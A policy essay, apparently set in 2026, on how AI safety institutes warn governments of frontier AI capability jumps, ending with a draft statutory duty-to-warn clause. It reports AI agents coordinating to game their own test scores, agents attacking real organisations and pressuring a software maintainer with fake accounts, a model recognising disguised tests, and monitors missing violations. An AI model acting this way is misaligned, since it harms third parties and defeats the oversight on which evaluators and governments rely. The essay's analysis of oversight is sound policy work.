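| Hugging Face break-in | July | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI |
| AISI test incident | Found on 28 July | AISI the same day | Unknown | Unknown | AISI, on 4 August |
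| Medicare portal | June | Unknown | September | Unknown | Unknown |
| AISI's letter | A trend over many months | In stages, from about February | By 29 November, and partly before | Conversations, then a letter | The Prime Minister |

These cases are a poor sample because they are known only through somebody's choice to reveal them. An alarming result that an official withheld would be missing from the table. AISI appears often partly because it publishes more than its counterparts, which doesn't prove that it warns more. The cases can show what is possible, such as an institute warning a prime minister without being required to, but not how often this happens or whether a legal duty would have made any of these warnings faster.

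### April: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before criminals had a similar tool. British ministers reacted quickly with an open letter to business leaders, dated 15 April. In the letter, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. Liz Kendall was then technology secretary, the minister responsible for AISI, and Dan Jarvis was a Cabinet Office minister.

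The next day, the press release *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (Wired-Gov, 2026) cited AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable than earlier models. AISI's work therefore informed a public warning within about two weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

It is much less clear what any government knew before the announcement. In Britain, a test result could have reached Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, quickly because Jade Leung worked for both him and AISI. But the dates when AISI first had access to the model and first briefed a minister do not appear to be public. If AISI was testing Mythos in March, ministers may have had weeks to prepare, but if it first had access on the day of the announcement, they had no more notice than anyone else.

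Under its agreement with Anthropic, CAISI could test the company's models before release. But Anthropic had already fallen out with the White House over military use of its models, and it isn't publicly known whether CAISI saw Mythos early or told the White House anything.

The EU was not yet ready to use its new powers. Its scientific panel had no members in April, and the Commission couldn't enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August. If Anthropic had planned to sell Mythos in the EU, it should have notified the Commission that a model of that size existed, but it wouldn't have had to mention hacking. There is no public sign that Japan, South Korea or Canada heard anything in advance.

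The Chancellor also warned banks to prepare for a major security event after Mythos uncovered thousands of previously unknown security flaws, according to Ritchie in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. It is not known who briefed the Chancellor.

Governments had time to act on Mythos mainly because Anthropic restricted access to it. If the company had released it to the public, the ministers' letter would have reached businesses after criminals could use the model. No rule in Britain or the United States required Anthropic to restrict access, and another developer might have decided differently.

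### July: Hugging Face and AISI's own test

OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only when Hugging Face reported it, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that summarises AISI's November letter. The post says that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart coordinated for five days to manipulate their own test scores, and that about 700 of them then took part in the attack.

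A duty on institutes to warn ministers would have made no difference at that stage, because an institute that relies on what a developer tells it can't learn what the developer has missed. AISI, CAISI and ministers could have known about the attack at the latest when OpenAI disclosed it later in July. It is not known whether OpenAI told any of them privately before then.

American legislators seem to have been poorly informed. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by mid-August members of Congress were demanding urgent action to find out what had happened. The White House had by then announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it, so outsiders can't check whether it requires anyone to report a breach like this one.

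The AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. It contained the incident within roughly an hour. AISI had been running a hacking challenge with access to the open internet and some of the models' safety filters turned off. Its *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In October, AISI added that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

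AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. Ministers presumably knew by then, because civil servants need authority to disclose official information, but the date AISI told them doesn't appear to be public. The timing was awkward because AISI had just changed departments.

AISI took a week to publish an account of the failure, which is quick for something so embarrassing, and it also released a technical report. But it had no external deadline for telling a minister. The incident-reporting rules in California, New York, South Korea and the EU apply to developers, so they would not have covered a government tester whose agents attacked somebody. An institute has the same reason as a company to delay news of its own mistakes, and AISI's remit left it free to do so.

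### June to September: the Australian Medicare portal

The longest known delay was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal in June and the government learned of it in September. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" ("Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach", Information Age, November 2026).

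The delay has at least two possible explanations. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for most of that time, just as it didn't know about the Hugging Face attack until the victim called. Or it may have known and not told the government. A reporting deadline would have helped only in the second case, because even a strict one, such as South Korea's 24 hours for safety incidents, starts when the company learns of the incident. It's unclear whether any country's AI safety institute knew before September. If AISI or CAISI did, its remit didn't require it to tell the Australian government.

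Like the Hugging Face attack, the breach would probably have fallen below California's reporting threshold. But an intruder in a government health system matters to a health minister even if it takes very little.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

Burnham knew much of what AISI's letter contained before he received it. The Prime Minister's Office wrote that he had spoken to AISI and to the heads of AI companies "over recent days". On Saturday 28 November he asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research. The letter reached him the next day, according to the Danish newspaper article *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026). He was due on Monday before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. A few days earlier, a cyberattack had forced the welfare department to take services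 offline.

So the Prime Minister did not first hear the warning on the date of the letter. It is also unclear whether AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, decided to write or whether Downing Street wanted something in writing before the hearing, and AISI's remit allows either.

Company heads have spoken directly to the Prime Minister since before AISI existed. In 2023 Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI told Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak later told The Star that the pace was "surprising even to them". That meeting led to the creation of AISI, so in 2026 Burnham could compare the companies' accounts with the institute's.

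#### The evidence

The four-page letter combined AISI's test results with figures from the companies. The hacking figures below come from Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026), and the others come from ai-monitor.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the length of hacking tasks AI can complete alone to double | Eight months | Under five months by February, and shorter for the strongest models since |
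| AI agents' work directed by an average OpenAI researcher in one working day | Half an eight-hour day, at the start of 2026 | Almost six eight-hour days |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by AI, with humans supervising | Under 1%, in February | 26% |

The fall in the doubling time from eight months to five makes a large difference within two years. If task length doubles every eight months, it grows 2.8-fold in a year (2^(12/8)) and eightfold in two. If it doubles every five months, it grows 5.3-fold in a year (2^(12/5)) and 28-fold in two. Hospital defences planned around the slower rate would soon be badly out of date.

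The other two measures relate to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. OpenAI's agents completed almost half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model the company had put in its "High" category for AI self-improvement. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated from companies' internal data that models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR had published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, so some of this evidence was probably public more than three weeks before the letter.

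The letter also described how hard it is to supervise so much automated work. About 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitoring flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity, and people read about 50 of them.

AI can check other AI, but not reliably. When testers used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for misbehaviour by another model, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made bad behaviour look justified. In 85% of runs in AISI's own evaluations, the same model recognised that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so a reassuring result is hard to trust.

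The evidence of faster progress is weaker than the evidence of poor oversight. Much of the evidence of progress comes from companies, which have commercial reasons to advertise how much of their work AI can do. Hours of agent work measure effort, some of which may be useless. Companies have less to gain from admitting that people read one flagged record in 2,000. AISI could also measure for itself how often a model recognised that it was being tested.

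#### The uncertainty and the conclusion

The directors' main conclusion was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they "remain highly uncertain" about this, according to Self's *Burnham* (2026). They stated more firmly that there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also judged that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

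Their last point matters most for a duty to warn. They wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If they are right, an institute that waits for such evidence will warn too late.

A strict duty might not have produced this letter. AISI's information was credible, but it probably wasn't specific enough for a test like the one in ICD 191. As far as the published accounts show, the directors described a trend and couldn't name a victim or a date. A duty based on a list of dangerous abilities would have required AISI to report individual test results, such as a new hacking score, but not to explain what the results meant together. The letter is good evidence for leaving staff free to warn about things that no legal trigger covers, but weaker evidence against having a trigger as well, since a minister could need both kinds of warning.

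#### Publication

Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, dated 29 November. The Prime Minister's Office put it on the government's website on 30 November, the day of the hearing. That evening the office also published *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

The Prime Minister effectively decided whether to publish the letter, since AISI couldn't have published it against his wishes. Burnham had a reason to publish it, because it supported the international agreement he was about to propose. A better test of the arrangement would be a letter that embarrassed him, such as one arguing that his government had ignored an earlier result. The public can't know whether AISI has ever written such a letter.

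MPs had found AISI harder to reach earlier in the year. On 7 September the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its July request to meet AISI had not been confirmed until that week, almost two months later. The committee had no right to be warned, but MPs can't question ministers about findings they don't know about.

Parliament also learned from the press about a gap in AISI's access. After the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Stan (2026) reported on 25 September, in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, that the White House wanted American agencies to review new models first "because they're American companies".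 AISI must have known quickly that it was missing a model, but it is unknown when it told the Prime Minister.

### The response

Burnham read the letter's main conclusion to MPs and told them the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He also said he didn't want to be alarmist and that it was not "all doom". He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, proposed a G20 agreement and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 next meets, in Miami.

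His domestic measures were mostly about cyberattacks. He ordered an investigation of the attack on the welfare department, as well as the review of every department's defences. Ministers will also amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that it commits them to consider whether its new rules should cover government services. They pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December.

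These measures suit a country under attack, but they address only part of the letter. AISI had warned about models that companies use internally to build newer models, sometimes for months before any government tester sees them. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Nothing he announced that day would compel a developer to show AISI an internal model or to slow its research. He may have judged that Britain can't do much alone about companies that are mostly American.

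The American government was unlikely to help. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He posted this two months before the letter, so it wasn't a reply, but it shows how differently the two leaders see the problem.

Critics objected for opposite reasons. In *Hyster-AI*, published two days after the hearing, Higgins (2026) argued that fears of AI spiralling out of human control "aren't based in actual reality" and dismissed the alarm over recursive self-improvement as panic, though he conceded that the idea seemed concerning. His scepticism is a useful check on distant predictions, since the directors themselves were highly uncertain about where the trend would lead. It does less to answer the measurements of how models behave now, because a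 monitor that misses half of known violations is a problem even if AI never learns to improve itself.

Others doubted that governments would do enough. ai-monitor praised the letter's sober tone and argued that laws that apply only when a model reaches the market come too late. Barker (2026) suggested in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the Prime Minister's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. Burnham hopes to sign an agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but he has accepted that the world can't wait that long to act.

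The public got one piece of practical advice. Barker reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, recommended opening a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against attacks. A second account is sensible in case one bank goes offline, but it has little to do with whether people can still control AI.

### Warnings from the cyber security centre and the Bank of England

Two other British bodies warned about AI during the year, each under its own remit. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) can speak directly to the organisations that have to repair their systems. When Kendall and Jarvis wrote to businesses in April, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, published a separate letter in the Financial Times urging organisations to improve their security. The NCSC has also said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within the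 next two years, according to The Straits Times.

The Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, advise the government and the public on protecting information. The Act specifies no event that would require GCHQ to warn anyone, so this is a power and not a duty. But the NCSC has a count of actual harm, which AISI often lacks. Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. A minister can grasp such a figure immediately, though part of the rise could come from victims getting better at spotting AI or from more of them reporting attacks.

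AISI and the NCSC worked well in sequence at the start of December. On 1 December, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) described a new practice network called Zero Energy. Its designers had reviewed its security and deliberately left no way in, so a model had to find one. A day later, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts and that the NCSC had told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

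AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, so ordinary users shouldn't be able to get the same result with the public version. Even so, the laboratory finding led to advice for hospitals and companies within about a day of publication. There is no public record of how long AISI and ministers had known the result by then. AISI's letter of 29 November already drew on tests of the same model.

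The Bank of England's warnings were slower and more formal. Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods, then deputy governors of the Bank, wrote to the Chancellor and two other cabinet ministers on 1 April about AI in financial services. Woods also ran the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank's arm for supervising banks and insurers. *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026) answered a letter ministers had sent on 28 January about AI-driven innovation. The reply came shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, but the timing was probably a coincidence, since ministers had asked for it in January.

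The Bank raised the risks from frontier models again in the last full week of November, just before AISI's letter. It has a regular occasion to do so because the law requires its Financial Policy Committee to report publicly on financial stability twice a year.

None of these statements is known to have been a notification under section 58 of the Financial Services Act. But the Bank would have to notify the Treasury immediately if it thought an AI-assisted attack might bring down a bank that the government would want to rescue. AISI would have had no such duty, even if it had seen the model behind the attack weeks earlier.

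## How to write a duty to warn for frontier AI

AISI's directors warned the Prime Minister in November 2026 although no law required it. To be sure of such a warning next time, a government would have to write a duty into law, and the text could fit on one page. Drafters would have to decide who must warn, what triggers a warning, who receives it and by when, who else may see it, what the recipient must do, and how to protect staff who speak up. Members of the US Congress have proposed several bills that could include such a clause, but published accounts of them don't mention a duty on an institute to warn anyone of a capability jump.

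### Designs from 2024 and 2025

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a plan for the coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. It borrowed the idea from cyber security, where a researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before telling the public. Under the plan, developers, testers and others who found evidence of a dangerous capability would report it to a government coordinator, who would pass it to the agencies and companies able to prepare a defence. Most AI laws still don't provide for passing reports on to those who could prepare a defence.

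Two U.S. Senate bills took other approaches. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024), which would have put the office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended. A 2025 bill, which congress.wiki reproduces, called for an oversight plan based on test results, including any evidence of self-replication, scheming or automated AI development. Those are sensible things to watch for, but a plan is too slow for reporting urgent findings.

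### The proposals of 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the House Science Committee approved in June, is the bill that would need the least change to create a duty to warn. It would establish CAISI in law, give it $20 million a year and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its director "may submit assessments and recommendations directly" to the National Security Council and the President's science office. This power to warn is valuable because the message wouldn't have to go through the Commerce Secretary. It would become a duty if Congress changed "may" to "must" and added a trigger and a deadline.

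The same bill would require a yearly report to two congressional committees. The report would have to cover new capabilities that could affect national security, including those the director expects AI systems to have in the coming years. Few official texts require such a forecast, which would help Congress judge later whether a result was surprising. But the report would follow the budget calendar, and this section of the bill would expire after five years.

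The other bills focus on developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive developers' incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could also order a developer to suspend a model, even one used only inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte isn't formally on the new version.

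*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, so the evaluators could see a capability jump months earlier than they do now. The bill's sponsors also promise incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

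The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Officials would have to measure that growth to enforce a bound, so a breach could also trigger a warning to ministers. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, so for over a year the Secretary might have the power to stop a dangerous model without the inspectors who could identify one.

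A narrower bill covers self-improving AI. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* says the government can't reliably tell when companies' internal capabilities "make a sudden, dramatic leap". The bill would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems do AI research, and would let evaluators request developers' own figures, including estimates of how much work is completed without human review. None of the other bills comes as close to monitoring for capability jumps. The announcement doesn't mention whom CAISI should tell if it detected one.

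Britain's proposal is international. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's presidency next year. The Prime Minister's Office lists four principles, which it calls guardrails:

- people keep control of AI, notice when it misbehaves and can intervene
- governments and the public "are told about the risks", and developers share what they know and report incidents promptly
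- outside experts can check how well developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The phrase "are told about the risks" does not specify who must do the telling or by when. Burnham could make the principle much more useful by asking each G20 government to pass serious warnings to the others within a day.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Closest provision to a duty to warn |
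|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved by committee in June; no sign of a floor vote | Director may write to the National Security Council |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; since revised | Developers report incidents to an Under Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Incident reporting; evaluators inside companies |
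| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Introduced after the Hugging Face attack | CAISI tracks AI's ability to do AI research |
| G20 "Manchester Compact" | Proposed on 30 November | Governments and the public "are told about the risks" |

None of the American bills is likely to pass soon. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Democrats take control in January, which may improve the bills' chances and gives drafters an opportunity to add a duty-to-warn clause.

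### Who must warn

A law could put the duty on the institute, its head, every evaluator, or the developer. A duty on the institute is easy to write, but after a missed warning each official could blame another. Giving the duty to the head avoids this. The law should also cover anyone acting as head, since CAISI has spent much of 2026 without a permanent director.

Placing the duty on every evaluator would get warnings to ministers fastest, but many evaluators with different ideas of danger would each be writing to ministers to protect themselves. It would be better for evaluators to tell the institute's head in writing and for the head to forward their account unedited. A head who disagrees could add a note but couldn't hold the warning back.

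Developers need their own duty to warn because they see their models first. Incident laws already impose part of this duty. A company can tell a regulator what its model did, but that report doesn't replace the institute's warning to a minister, because the institute can compare the model with competing models and judge what the result means for the country.

Some governments also test models through more than one agency, so the law should apply to every public body that evaluates frontier models. In the United States, a duty on CAISI alone would not cover anything the NSA discovered in its classified hacking tests.

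### What should trigger a warning

A duty to warn is easiest to enforce when a test score triggers it. The law could require a warning when a model first breaks into a particular practice network without human help, and anyone with the results could check whether the institute had complied. But models quickly become too capable for a given test. GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest network in every attempt, so AISI can no longer use that network to tell leading models apart.

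A trend can reveal a jump that a single score would not show, but only if the institute writes down its forecast before it tests the next model. Suppose the longest hacking task that AI can complete takes a human expert five hours in January, and the institute expects this to double every five months. Its forecast for June is then ten hours, perhaps with a range of seven to 14. If a model released in June manages 20 hours, it is well outside that range and has reached the level the institute expected in November. A minister can use that fact to bring forward a hospital's repairs by five months.

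An institute could set its forecast ranges so wide that it never has to warn. Outside experts could review the ranges, or the institute could publish them.

An incident leaves less room for argument because something has already happened, but that also makes it a late trigger for a warning. American drafters have been moving towards a broader definition of an incident. Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Unlike the laws of California and New York, the draft didn't require actual harm before an event counted as a critical safety incident, but it left out models that deceive their developers, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. The July version of the FRONTIER Act includes deception, and it counts loss of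 control even if nobody gets hurt. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

Expert judgement covers whatever the other triggers miss, such as the overall trend that AISI's directors described in November. But officials under pressure can always decide they aren't worried yet. Borrowing the Bank of England's test would narrow this discretion, because staff would have to ask whether ministers may soon face an urgent decision.

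These triggers miss different cases, so a good clause would require a warning when any of the four applies. The list of dangerous abilities should go well beyond hacking. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments on President Trump's June order, the researcher Theo Bearman asks officials to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

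The law itself should include the first version of the list. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks but left a federal agency to define which attacks counted. More than three years later, the agency still hadn't finished the rule. Officials also need to be able to extend the law's coverage. The July FRONTIER Act would let them raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so they couldn't use that authority to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power than the threshold.

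### How many warnings would be wrong

Any trigger will produce false alarms, and when real jumps are rare, even a good test will produce many. The figures here are assumptions chosen to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose an institute tests 40 models in a year, and two of them (5%) have a real capability jump. Its test catches 80% of real jumps and wrongly flags 10% of the other models.

Correct warnings: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6

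False warnings: 38 × 0.1 = 3.8

Share that are right: 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 3.8) = 30%

Most of the warnings are wrong, even though the test is right about nine models in ten. There are 19 ordinary models for every real jump, so a small error rate among the ordinary models produces more false warnings than correct ones.

The institute could run a second test and warn only if both tests flag the model. If the second test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, the correct warnings fall to 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28 and the false ones to 38 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.38. About 77% of the warnings would then be correct.

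| Rule | Correct warnings a year | False warnings a year | Share right | Jumps missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.6 | 3.8 | 30% | 0.4 |
| Both of two tests | 1.28 | 0.38 | 77% | 0.72 |
| Either of two tests | 1.92 | 7.22 | 21% | 0.08 |
| One test, if 20% of models show a jump | 6.4 | 3.2 | 67% | 1.6 |

Requiring both tests makes the institute miss nearly twice as many real jumps. The gain also shrinks if the tests share a flaw. If half of the first test's false alarms also show up on the second, perhaps because both tests give the model too many hints, only 40% of the warnings are right. The second test should therefore come from a different team using different methods.

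The table's last row matters when progress is rapid, because a warning from the same test is far more believable when jumps are common. Ministers who got used to ignoring warnings in a quiet year could make a serious mistake if they keep ignoring them as jumps become more frequent.

A graded alert gets most of the benefit of the second test without losing as many real jumps. The institute sends a provisional warning as soon as one test flags a model, and upgrades it to a confirmed warning if the second test also flags the model. With the assumed figures, ministers get 5.4 provisional warnings a year, or one about every ten weeks, and a confirmed warning about every seven months. The second test fails to confirm 3.74 of the provisional warnings each year, and 0.32 of those are real jumps. That is about 9%, compared with 5% among all models, so the institute should keep watching the unconfirmed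 models for a while.

How sure a minister needs to be depends on what an action costs and how much damage it would prevent. Suppose bringing forward a software update in hospitals costs £2 million and would prevent £20 million of damage if the jump is real. Updating early is worthwhile if the chance of a real jump is above 10%, so a provisional warning is enough. Taking the same hospitals offline for a weekend might cost £50 million and prevent £100 million of damage. That is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%, so the minister should wait for confirmation unless an attack has already begun.

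No institute knows its real error rates. At two jumps a year, an institute would need five years to see ten, which is barely enough to tell an 80% detection rate from a 60% one.

### The recipient and the deadline

If the warning goes to a single named minister, that minister can't claim that a colleague was handling it. But in all the countries covered here, the minister who would receive it also promotes the AI industry. Sending the warning to the head of government's office at the same time would make it harder for the minister to withhold or ignore it. Adding more recipients would make it easier for each to claim that another was handling the warning, and they aren't needed because the minister can pass it to the departments that run hospitals or power stations.

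In the United States, the equivalents would be the Commerce Secretary and the National Security Adviser. A statute should name an office likely to outlast the Super Intelligence Force, which a president created by announcement and could dissolve the same way.

The deadline should run from when a staff member first has reason to suspect a danger. If it ran from the end of the institute's assessment, as the deadline in the international health rules does, a slow assessment would postpone the duty. Twenty-four hours is enough for a first notice, which need only describe the model, the result and the evaluators' doubts.

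A full assessment takes longer than a day. Bearman notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allowed them, and wants the government to use all of its 30 days with a covered model. Requiring a first notice within a day still leaves time for careful testing, because the evaluator can tell the minister about an odd result and then run the second test over the next week.

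### Secrecy and publication

A private warning gives hospitals time to repair their systems before attackers learn of the danger, while a public warning lets everyone prepare and makes it hard for a minister to do nothing. It is usually better to warn privately first and give Parliament or Congress a record soon afterwards.

In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee could receive the warnings and the minister's replies. Its members already read secret material, though Parliament might have to widen the committee's remit. The institute could also publish yearly figures on how many warnings it gave and how many turned out to be right. These would not reveal any company's secrets, and within a few years ministers could use them to judge whether to trust the warnings. An immediate public warning makes sense when people can protect themselves, for example by installing an update.

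### What the minister must do

The weakest option is a duty to acknowledge the warning, which shows only that someone received it. The strongest is automatic action, such as a law that suspends a model's release whenever the institute gives a warning. If warnings relied on the single test above, this law would delay almost four harmless models a year to stop fewer than two dangerous ones, and companies would fight every result in court.

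A written reply with reasons is a reasonable middle course. The minister would have to say what the government will do, or why it will do nothing, much as recipients of the European Systemic Risk Board's recommendations must. The reply should cover the government's own preparations as well as its dealings with the company, because British ministers have little power over an American developer but can order checks on hospital networks the same day.

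### Protecting staff who warn

An evaluator may reasonably fear for their career if they warn a minister, because the warning could delay a valuable release and turn out to be wrong. Employees of AI companies face this risk too. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, and that one of them attributed their dismissal to "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI".

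An institute's staff need slightly different protection from what laws such as California's give developers' employees. British law already protects most workers who report a danger to health or safety to their employer, unless the disclosure is itself a crime, but it doesn't guarantee that the report reaches a minister. A duty to warn should therefore let any member of staff write to the minister directly, in case the institute's head blocks or delays a warning.

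The protection should depend on good faith, meaning that the person honestly and reasonably believed the warning when they gave it. It shouldn't cover someone who invents a result or leaks a secret to a newspaper. The lesson of the L'Aquila trials is to keep a written record of the evidence, which would also protect an evaluator who found nothing alarming.

### Objections to a duty

Companies might share less with an institute that has to report every alarming result. The AI Security and Innovation Act includes two protections meant to reassure them. CAISI would need a developer's consent to publish what the developer gave it, and no American government could use the information "to regulate an activity" of that company. The ban on publication would still allow a private warning. The ban on regulation goes too far, because officials who learned from CAISI that a model was dangerous might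 be unable to use that evidence to restrict it. It would be better to protect companies from fines based on what they volunteer, while leaving ministers free to act in an emergency.

The law can also discourage companies from withdrawing from testing. If the institute has to tell ministers whenever a developer refuses to show it a model, refusing will attract attention. Some companies may still refuse, but ministers will know which models the government hasn't tested.

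A more serious problem is that staff might warn too often to protect themselves from blame. No AI safety institute has had a duty to warn, so nobody knows how many warnings its staff would send. Making warnings provisional limits the harm from each false alarm, and yearly figures would make it clear if an institute was warning about everything. Protecting staff also helps, since people who fear blame for silence tend to report too much. The remaining risk is probably worth accepting, because a warning every ten weeks would add little to a minister's reading.

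A minister could also reply politely and do nothing. No wording of the duty can prevent that, because elected ministers have to be free to decide that a risk is worth taking. But the reply would be dated and carry the minister's name, and a committee of Parliament would have a copy. A minister who expects to have to explain it after a disaster has a good reason to read the warning carefully.

### A model clause

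The clause below is for Britain. Parliament could pass it without turning AISI into a separate legal body, because the duty falls on a named official. In 2026 it would have required AISI to tell ministers about its own rogue agents by 29 July and, in September, to report within a day of noticing that American companies were withholding new models. The forecast trigger might have made the biggest difference. By February, hacking ability was already growing faster than its earlier trend, so if AISI had based its forecast on that trend, ministers could have received a written warning about nine months before the November letter.

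1. The head of the AI Security Institute, or anyone acting as head, must warn the Minister for AI and the Prime Minister in writing within 24 hours of any member of staff first having reason to suspect that:
   - (a) an AI model has an ability listed in the Schedule;
   - (b) a test result lies outside the range that the Institute last forecast in writing;
   - (c) an AI model has escaped its operators' control, or has attacked anyone without permission, including during the Institute's own tests;
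   - (d) a developer has refused or withdrawn access to a model that the Institute asked to test; or
   - (e) ministers may soon have to make an urgent decision for any other reason connected with what AI can do.
2. In case of doubt, the head must warn. Missing information does not justify delay.
3. The warning must include the evaluators' own account of the evidence and their doubts. It is provisional until a second, independent test or other strong evidence confirms it. The head must tell both recipients promptly if the Institute confirms, changes or withdraws it.
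4. The Minister must reply in writing within seven days of a provisional warning and within 48 hours of a confirmed one. The reply must set out what the government will do, or why it will do nothing.
5. The Minister must send the warning and the reply to the Intelligence and Security Committee within 30 days. Each year the Institute must publish the number of warnings it gave and the number that proved right.
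6. Nobody may punish a member of staff for a warning given in good faith, even if it proves wrong. If the head does not send a warning on time, any member of staff may send it directly.

The Schedule lists an AI's ability to (i) help an untrained person make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; (ii) break into well-defended computer networks without human help; (iii) copy itself to other computers or evade human control; and (iv) carry out AI research with little or no human involvement. The Minister may add to this list by regulations, but only Parliament may shorten it.
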